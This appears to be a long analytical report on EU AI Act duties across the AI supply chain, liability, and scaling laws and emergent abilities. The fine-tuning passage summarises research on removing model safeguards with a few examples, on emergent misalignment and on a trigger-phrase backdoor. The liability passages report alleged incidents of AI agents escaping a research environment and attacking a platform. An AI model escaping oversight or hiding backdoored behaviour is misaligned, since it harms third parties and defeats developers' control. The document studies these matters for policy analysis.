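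Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic has signed it, according to Mondaq, and Meta has refused, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that refuses has the same legal duties as one that signs, but it must persuade the Commission that it meets them in another adequate way.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, criticise the Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. They argue that when a popular model produces biased output, the errors spread into hiring, lending and content moderation, even if the model isn't at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for discrimination, where a mediocre model in a popular recruitment product could do more damage than a better one that few employers use. It is less convincing for weapons or hacking, where the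 danger depends much more on what the model can do.

### Models released for free

Providers are exempt from both documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

The Commission interprets "free" strictly. PPC Land reports that a provider loses the exemption if it charges for commercial use, or if it collects personal data in exchange for access, unless the data is for security. The Commission's guidelines for providers (European Commission, 2025) allow reasonable safety measures, such as checking users' identity, as long as they don't discriminate unfairly.

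The exemption rests partly on the idea that an open model is already transparent, which is only partly true. A bank can download the parameters and test the model as much as it likes, which it can't do with a closed model, but the parameters don't show which faults the developer found during testing. The law also appears inconsistent, because Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its suppliers on information and technical access. The article exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but explicitly not suppliers of GPAI models. On its face, then, a bank that downloads a free model for credit scoring needs an agreement with a developer that may not know the bank is using its model.

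### Duties that come with the use

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a lift, or if Annex III lists its purpose. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples from that list. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records, make human oversight possible and assess the system against the legal requirements before anyone uses it. The deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to supervise the system.

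Some systems with a listed purpose are not classed as high-risk because they only do preparatory work. *EU AI Act News* (2026), an update from the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how the Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 would define such work. Pointing a recruiter to relevant data can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a decisive role. If a recruiter asks a chatbot "Which of these applicants speak Polish?" and then "Who is the best?", answering the first question may be preparatory, but answering the second is not.

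Whether a system counts as high-risk still depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider describes. The draft guidelines make it harder to avoid regulation with a disclaimer. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of its purpose. Excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough, according to Freshfields, another law firm. The provider would have to describe the intended use across its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that words everything carefully could probably still keep a general assistant out of the high-risk class.

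The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, but did not change the timetable for models.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce those duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 |
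| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for systems that are high-risk as safety components of products |

Model developers' duties under the Act take effect more than two years before most of the matching duties for lenders and employers.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to withdraw a model, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. No fine appears to be on public record so far. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for these rules, has mostly held technical discussions with companies and expected these to intensify after August. It intends to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails. This approach may be sensible for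 a new regulator with much to learn, but it makes the rules' effect hard for outsiders to judge.

### When a system's purpose changes

According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a company becomes the provider, and takes on the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new one. The Omnibus specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing.

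However, the original provider does not have to give this help if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. Any supplier of a general assistant has an obvious reason to specify this. A customer that does so anyway could then have all the duties of a provider but no right under Article 25 to the information it needs to fulfil them.

Suppose a bank builds a credit-scoring assistant on a general model that it accesses online through the developer's programming interface. Some months later, its human resources staff start using the assistant to rank job applicants. The table shows the duties at each step once the high-risk rules apply.

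| Step | Model developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Developer releases the model in the EU | Article 53 duties, and Article 55 duties if the model has systemic risk | None |
| Bank builds and uses the credit-scoring assistant | Same duties, plus a written agreement with the bank on information and technical access | Provider and deployer duties for a high-risk system, including an assessment of its effects on fundamental rights |
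| Staff rank job applicants with it | No new statutory duties | Either stop the practice or assess the system for hiring, and tell applicants that it uses AI |

When the bank builds the assistant, it becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system but not of the underlying model, since it has hardly changed the model. The model's developer doesn't become responsible for the bank's lending decisions.

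The hiring step is harder to place under the Act, because Article 25's rule on changes of purpose covers only systems that were not high-risk before, and this one already was. However, the Act's definition of a substantial modification includes a change to the purpose for which a provider has assessed a system. The bank is still the provider, but its assessment doesn't cover hiring, since tests on loan repayments can't show whether the assistant treats job applicants fairly. A different regulator may also be in charge, because financial supervisors oversee a bank's high-risk AI only where it is directly connected with financial services.

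The purpose may also have changed without anyone at the bank deciding to change it. A recruiter with 200 CVs may simply have used the assistant because it was available. With older software, a new purpose usually needed a project and a budget, which gave the compliance department a chance to notice. The Act requires providers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, so the bank should probably have let only the credit team use the assistant or blocked requests to assess CVs.

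The result would differ if the bank had bought a general office assistant from another company. If that supplier had clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the bank would become the provider when it adopted the assistant to rank applicants, and the supplier would have no duty to help. If the supplier had advertised the assistant for any office task, the supplier would have been the provider of a high-risk system from the start under the draft guidelines.

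The bank's high-risk duties don't apply before 2 December 2027. Mayer Brown says a system in service before that date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that deploys its assistant early and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid the duties for years. Existing laws on data protection and discrimination apply in the meantime.

### Which models count, and who becomes a provider

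The Act defines a GPAI model by its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but it doesn't specify how wide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. A model probably counts if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says this much compute is typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large dataset. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model of that size would train on about 17 trillion tokens. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above this threshold and perhaps 126 more, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

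The criterion is only indicative, and the guidelines list exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP to read text aloud exceeds the threshold and generates speech, but it isn't a GPAI model because it performs only one task. A chess model trained with the same amount of compute isn't one either. A model below the threshold can qualify if it is general enough. Compute therefore gives a quick first answer, but in doubtful cases someone still has to examine what the model can do.

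A company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but the Commission considers this justified only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission reasons that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a modification will change the systemic risk. If the original was an ordinary GPAI model, a company whose modification meets the test has to document only its own changes. If the original had systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

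A third of the original training compute is a high threshold. Fine-tuning usually leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so by the same formula a third of the compute means a third of the tokens. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a modifier would need about 5.2 trillion, nearly four times as many as DeepMind used to train Chinchilla from scratch. The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

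If a modifier can't find out or estimate the compute used to train the original model, a fixed threshold applies instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and a third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26, some fifty times the fixed threshold. A firm that doesn't know the original compute could therefore become a provider after far less training than one that does.

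### Small changes with large effects

The one-third rule is probably not a good test, because there is strong evidence that the amount of retraining doesn't predict how much a model's behaviour changes.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues published *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own service on ten examples of harmful requests with compliant answers, for less than $0.20. They then gave the model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies. The share of clearly harmful replies rose from under 2% to nearly 90%. Developers can also make a model less safe without meaning to. When the model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, an ordinary collection of instructions and helpful answers, the share rose from about 5% to roughly 30%.

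These models are now old, and developers have since added checks to their fine-tuning services. These checks mostly look for harmful training data, but *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Betley, Tan and colleagues, showed that the harm can spread far beyond the subject of the data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. None of the examples concerned values, people or AI. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model grade the answers. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The misaligned answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and dangerous advice to a user who was merely bored.

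In two control experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did one fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. So the apparent intention behind the flawed code seems to have mattered, not just the code itself. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present but almost none otherwise, so a buyer who tested the model without knowing the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

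The 20% figure overstates how often an ordinary user would see this, because the team chose those eight questions for the interesting answers they produced. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%. The effect also varied between models and was weaker in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Even a 6% rate would produce many such answers in a product with millions of users.

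If each of the 6,000 examples was 500 tokens long, the set contained 3 million tokens. A run of that size on Llama 3.1 405B would have to be about 1.7 million times larger to trigger the one-third rule. The rule is therefore a very poor measure of changes in behaviour. It is a better measure of changes in capability, because the models in both experiments gained few new abilities and mainly became more likely to do things they could already do.

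A much lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to weaken a model's safeguards, so any threshold low enough to catch them would treat almost everyone who adjusts a model as a provider, including students and companies that supply software to dentists. A better test would be whether the modification weakens the model's safeguards, which a modifier could check by running a standard set of evaluations before and after. The Commission's broader criterion, a significant change in systemic risk, allows for such a test.

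Duties based on use will often close the gap. If the bank fine-tunes its model on old loan decisions and makes it worse in some unexpected way, the bank is still the provider of a high-risk system and must test it. The gap is widest when someone removes the safeguards from a downloadable model and publishes the result with no stated purpose. That person has used too little compute to become a provider of the model and has declared no high-risk use, so responsibility stays with the original provider. If the model has systemic risk, the original provider must consider such modifications in its risk assessment, but it can't withdraw the copies.

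### Models that never leave the company

Most of these duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, so a developer might avoid them by using its best model only internally. Such a model can still harm outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) points out that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the attack, by OpenAI's own account.

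The Act applies to some internal uses of a model. Under the 2025 guidelines, a developer counts as placing a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model used only to tidy the company's meeting notes would be exempt. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) sets out a similar exception for a provider that builds a model into its own system, but the exception doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

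A developer may use an internal model to write the code and run the experiments for its next commercial model. One could argue that this process is essential to a product, or that the product is the next model and the internal one is just a tool. Location also matters. If a model runs in California and only staff there use it, it is hard to see how the developer has placed it on the EU market, even if its agents attack a European website.

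Duties can begin before a model is released. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pretraining run, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 FLOP. This helps with models intended for the market, but it is less clear that it helps with a research model the developer never intends to sell, which may be the company's most capable model.

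### Who pays when the chain fails

The AI Act mostly provides for fines and orders, so people who suffer harm have to seek compensation under other laws. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. A victim of a defective product won't have to prove negligence, and can claim against the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A foundation model could well be such a component. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

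The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not being unfairly denied a job. Applicants ranked by the bank's assistant would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law, and would normally make their claim against the bank first. They might then have to show what happened inside a model that the bank can't inspect. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made this kind of proof easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

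In the United States, plaintiffs are testing which companies in the AI supply chain can be held liable. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen candidates. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but did not decide whether anyone had discriminated. The theory suits a company that screens applicants for employers, but it would be much harder to apply to the developer of a general model on which such a product is built.

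California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court, involves no downstream firm. The state says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026)). Hundreds of agents allegedly escaped a research environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told NPR that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

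The state's two main claims are that OpenAI misled consumers about how safely it tests its models, and that the attacks created a public nuisance by disrupting local organisations and services, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Neither claim depends on a product's intended purpose or on who deployed it, which helps when the harm happened before release. But the consumer claim is about what OpenAI told the public, so a developer that promised less might be safer from it. Public nuisance claims against manufacturers are also unpredictable. A California appeals court accepted one against lead paint makers in 2017, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected one against an opioid maker in 2021.

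Earlier state suits against OpenAI concerned harm that users suffered or caused. Florida sued in June over ChatGPT's alleged dangers, citing two shootings (Action News Jax), and Reuters reports that eight more states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT coached people to harm themselves or others. In those cases OpenAI both made the model and ran the product, so no other firm could share the blame.

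In the week California filed its suit, a panel advising the state's governor recommended more specific duties. CalMatters reports that the panel wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and to show that they can shut down their models in an emergency. It also wants independent auditors to test models, perhaps with the state choosing the auditor. If legislators adopt these proposals, a court could decide whether a developer had met a written duty, which is easier than deciding whether a runaway software test was a nuisance. But the panel dealt only with catastrophic risks, so its proposals would not help the bank's job applicants.

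## How prediction error falls as models, data and compute grow

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for systemic risk makes sense only if training compute is a reasonable guide to a model's capabilities. The strongest evidence that it is comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its number of parameters, amount of training data or training compute. Researchers find these formulas by experiment, and no theory guarantees that they hold beyond the models tested.

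A team fits a scaling law by training dozens or hundreds of small models of different sizes on different amounts of data and recording the final loss of each. It then plots the losses on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor. If the points lie close to a straight line, the loss follows a power law, L = k / X^α, where L is the loss and X is model size, data or compute. Every doubling of X then shrinks the loss by the same percentage. The team fits the constants k and α, extends the line to a model it hasn't trained yet, and ideally trains that model to check the prediction.

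Loss can also fall predictably with scale in models trained on data other than language. *Predict before you train* (2026) describes a model that learns from records of particle collisions. The team fitted its loss predictions using only runs of up to 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then trained five further models. The largest error in the predicted losses was 0.66%.

### The first power laws for language models

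The formulas that made AI companies confident about scale came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. The team, mostly from OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As long as nothing else was in short supply, loss fell as a power law in each of three quantities:

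- parameters, with an exponent of 0.076;
- training tokens, with an exponent of 0.095;
- training compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

These exponents are small. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, and using ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. But the trends held over more than six orders of magnitude, and the design of the network made little difference. Changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. Loss on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, was somewhat higher but fell at a similar rate.

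Kaplan and colleagues also worked out how to divide additional compute between model size and training data. They concluded that most of it should go to larger models, so that ten times the compute would mean about 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. Developers largely followed this advice. GPT-3 used about 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter, and several larger, later models used about the same number.

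### The Chinchilla formula

The advice turned out to be wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion tokens. They described the results with one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

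E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. Almost any writer would finish "the capital of France is" with "Paris", but nobody can be sure how the next chapter of a novel begins. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from the limited amount of training text. Adding only data shrinks B/D^β towards zero but leaves A/N^α unchanged, and adding only parameters does the reverse.

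For a given amount of compute, some balance between parameters and tokens gives the lowest loss. Hoffmann and colleagues looked for this balance in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes on varying amounts of text and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and varied the model size within each. An intermediate size had the lowest loss, because smaller models lacked the capacity to fit the text and larger ones were trained on too little of it. Third, they fitted the formula to all the runs and calculated the best balance from its constants. All three methods indicated that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, so ten times the compute means roughly three times as many of each.

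Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers reduce it gradually during training, and the results are best when the reduction ends at the same time as the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run and relied on losses measured partway through, which distorted the comparison between adding text and adding parameters. Many of their models were also very small.

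DeepMind tested the new advice against Gopher, its model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute, but with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the tokens. That compute was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the team had also improved the training algorithm in the meantime and had only these two runs at that scale. Still, the smaller model did clearly better, even though a rule based on compute would have applied equally to both.

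### A corrected fit, and what ten times the compute buys

The formula was sound, but DeepMind published inaccurate constants for it. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered it from a chart in DeepMind's paper. They read each run's model size and compute from the position of a dot, and its loss from the dot's colour. The published constants fitted these points badly. They also implied that the optimal ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had used 20 for Chinchilla.

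One cause was rounding. β was 0.2849, and writing it as 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other cause was a mistake in the program that searches for the best constants. Such a search can get stuck, so the standard procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes, starts it from a grid of initial guesses (4,500 for this formula). DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all training runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the search stopped too early, as one of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explained a suspiciously narrow margin of error that would have required about 600,000 training runs.

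Besiroglu and colleagues let the search finish and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with DeepMind's other two methods. The table applies this formula, together with C = 6ND, to three compute budgets. It gives the best model size for each and the loss that results.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
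|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 312 billion | 5.3 trillion | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.912 |
| 10^26 | 1.0 trillion | 16.4 trillion | 0.032 | 0.031 | 1.880 |
| 10^27 | 3.3 trillion | 50 trillion | 0.021 | 0.020 | 1.859 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the remaining removable loss. The absolute gain shrinks each time, from 0.032 to 0.021, and halving the removable loss takes almost 50 times the compute. The curve has no kink at 10^25 FLOP, so a legal threshold there needs other evidence to support it.

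A fall in loss from 1.912 to 1.880 is less than 2%, and it raises the probability the model typically gives to the correct next token from 14.8% to 15.3%. This improvement applies to every token, so over a passage of 500 tokens, the larger model would typically give the whole text about eight million times the probability that the smaller model does. Gains in usefulness therefore don't have to shrink as gains in loss do.

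These figures are less precise than they look. The largest of DeepMind's nine compute budgets was less than 1/3,000 of 10^25 FLOP. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs that fitted poorly, and including them raised the estimate of E, the loss floor, to 1.89, which is above the total loss in the second row. Nobody knows precisely where the floor is. Their fit is also compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at 10^26 FLOP.

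Developers often train smaller models on more data than the best balance would suggest, because that balance minimises only training compute. By the same formula, a model half the size of the one in the first row can still reach a loss of 1.912 if it is trained on about 13.5 trillion tokens. Training then takes 26% more compute, but each answer takes half as much. With ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic and 500-token answers, the savings would offset the extra training compute within a week. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) reviews research that favours training small models for longer when demand is high, and other work in which scaling laws remained accurate for such models. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, roughly twice the Chinchilla ratio.

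This practice, called overtraining, slightly weakens the link between compute and capability. An overtrained model can exceed a compute threshold while predicting text no better than a balanced model below it.

### When fresh text runs short

The formula assumes that every training token is new. The model in the table's last row would need 50 trillion tokens, and public text is finite, so developers may have to train on the same text more than once.

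Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how training on repeated text instead of new text affects a model's loss. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some on hundreds of passes through the same text. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

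They then replaced D in the Chinchilla formula with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* a constant that they estimated at about 15. For a developer with one trillion unique tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Passes over the data | Tokens processed | Equivalent in fresh tokens |
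|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.5 trillion |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 14.9 trillion |

However often the developer repeats the text, it can never be worth more than 16 trillion fresh tokens. The last row probably overstates the benefit of repetition, because some models in the experiments got worse partway through when they trained for 44 passes, and the formula can't represent that. A developer who keeps repeating the same text can add FLOP almost without limit while the model barely improves.

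*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most training sets, at more than 100 trillion tokens, and typical training sets at between 200 billion and 20 trillion. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expects developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner with heavy overtraining. This estimate already allows for repeated passes over the text, which raised it two- to fivefold according to Epoch AI, so multiplying it by four would count the repetition twice.

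The corrected formula implies that a balanced training run would need 300 trillion tokens at about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about 80 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. A run using 100 tokens per parameter would use up the available text at about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, 11 times the Grok 4 estimate. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially, and that good code, mathematics and medical text are already scarce.

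Synthetic data, meaning text written by other models, could fill part of the gap. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared mixtures of web text and synthetic text. Synthetic text alone was not significantly better than web text alone, but every type of synthetic text worked better when mixed with web text. With textbook-style synthetic text, a mixture that was one-third synthetic overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one that was two-thirds synthetic did worse than pure web text.

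Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds, across the wider research, that mixing synthetic and human text can make training five to ten times faster in some cases without improving the final result. It finds no definitive evidence that synthetic text can fully make up for a shortage of human text in pretraining. For now, synthetic data seems more useful for supplementing the existing supply than for replacing it.

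### Whether the laws still hold for the largest models

At the start of 2025, many people in the industry thought more pretraining had stopped producing worthwhile gains. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large runs. He warned that laws based on pretraining compute would become less effective if progress came from other sources, such as giving models more time to reason. By September, Owen (2025), in *What will AI look like in 2030?*, argued that scaling was likely to continue to the end of the decade and that developers could probably overcome limits on data, power and money. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in the question, commissioned that report.

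A scaling law can hold even when a model is disappointing. The corrected formula predicts that ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 2% at this scale, so a company could get the predicted improvement and still feel it had wasted its money. Testing the law requires comparing a large model's measured loss with a prediction made from smaller models. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing parameter counts and dataset sizes for several of their largest models, so outsiders can't make this comparison for the leading models.

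The public tests use much smaller models, and their results are good but not perfect. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reanalysed DeepMind's runs, the largest of which had about 16 billion parameters. It fitted a power law to the 221 models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted the losses of 23 larger ones with an average error of 1.34%. That error is nearly as large as the whole gain from ten times the compute. A slightly curved formula reduced the error to 0.79%, which is consistent with a bend that Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed in their own results.

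*Skaling* (2026) proposes another revision of the Chinchilla formula. On one public collection of runs, the revision cut the prediction error for larger models by about two-thirds, but it was hardly better than the original for the runs furthest from the fitted data. When both formulas were fitted to only part of the collection, the revision was far more accurate even for the furthest runs. The choice of formula and of training runs can therefore greatly affect the accuracy of long extrapolations.

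The reliability of scaling laws also depends on how carefully the experiments are run. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that an earlier survey found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and judged those based on small models unreliable. With each run rigorously tuned, the 2026 paper found regular laws even among models with a few million parameters, though it still advises caution in extending them.

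This work supports the scaling laws well for models that researchers can examine. It gives no sign of a sudden break in the laws, but it can't rule one out at the scale that matters for regulation.

### What a lower loss leaves open

Loss figures from different companies are not comparable. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the constants in their scaling laws depend on how a developer splits text into tokens. A regulator could therefore replace a compute threshold with a loss threshold only if every developer tested on the same text and measured loss in the same way.

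The loss is also an average over all kinds of text, most of it harmless. Suppose one token in 10,000 comes from writing about a dangerous laboratory technique, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 1. The model would be much better at that subject, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0002, far too little to detect in these fits. Chinchilla improved greatly on Gopher overall, but did worse in four of the 57 exam subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics.

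*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that loss is a good summary of ability. It compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on paraphrased text, and found that those with the same loss performed about equally well on other tasks. But its models had at most 600 million parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones, and models that perform equally well on ordinary tests may still differ in rare and dangerous skills.

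A model's loss is an even weaker guide to the harm it may do. DeepMind generated 25,000 text samples from each of its large models Chinchilla and Gopher, and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. Chinchilla predicted text better, but the difference in average toxicity was negligible (0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher). Scaling laws also cover only pretraining, not the reinforcement learning or extra inference compute that can improve a model later.

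In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters predicted on average that the best score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, would reach 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla had already scored 67.6% by March 2022. DeepMind had planned the model with a formula that predicts loss but not exam scores.

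## Whether new capabilities can be predicted from scale

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its compute fairly well. Predicting an exam score from that loss is much harder because an exam tests particular skills.

Rules based on compute depend on predicting capabilities from scale. A legislator who writes a threshold into a statute has to guess what models above it will be able to do years later, and an EU provider has to notify the Commission of a model before anyone can test the finished version. If capabilities grow steadily, regulators can use smaller models to anticipate what larger ones will do. If capabilities appear suddenly, regulators can use a threshold only to choose which models to examine, and they have to wait for test results before making the important decisions.

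### Abilities that small models don't reveal

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Such an ability can't be predicted by simply extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, scores stay at the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply.

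GPT-3 models got almost nothing right on simple arithmetic, such as three-digit addition, until their training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP, so the same ability can appear at different amounts of compute in different model families. On MMLU, models trained with around 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while those with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

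One example is Word in Context, a test in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance, and OpenAI suggested that GPT-3's design might be poorly suited to the task. But PaLM, which Google later trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, scored above chance with a broadly similar design. Extrapolating from the earlier scores would have predicted no improvement.

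### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow come from the way researchers score the tests. It found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One rule gives credit only if the whole answer matches exactly, and the other only if the model rates the correct option highest, so neither gives any credit for an answer that is nearly right.

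Suppose a task takes ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the model completes the task with probability p^10. The table also gives results for a fifty-step task.

| Success on one step (p) | Loss per step, −ln(p) | Success on ten steps | Success on fifty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
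| 0.80 | 0.22 | 11% | under 0.01% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 61% |

If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 0.80 to 0.95, it goes from usually failing a task that requires ten correct steps to usually succeeding. Developers also tend to train only a few sizes of model, and *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that a few scattered points on such a steep curve look like a sudden change. Small tests make the change look even more sudden because they can miss low success rates. A model that gets each step right half the time would solve about one ten-step task in a thousand, so it would most likely score zero on a test of 100 such tasks.

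Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that added four-digit numbers. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct digits, instead of requiring an exact sum, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that the smaller models did better than chance. They also produced artificial "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

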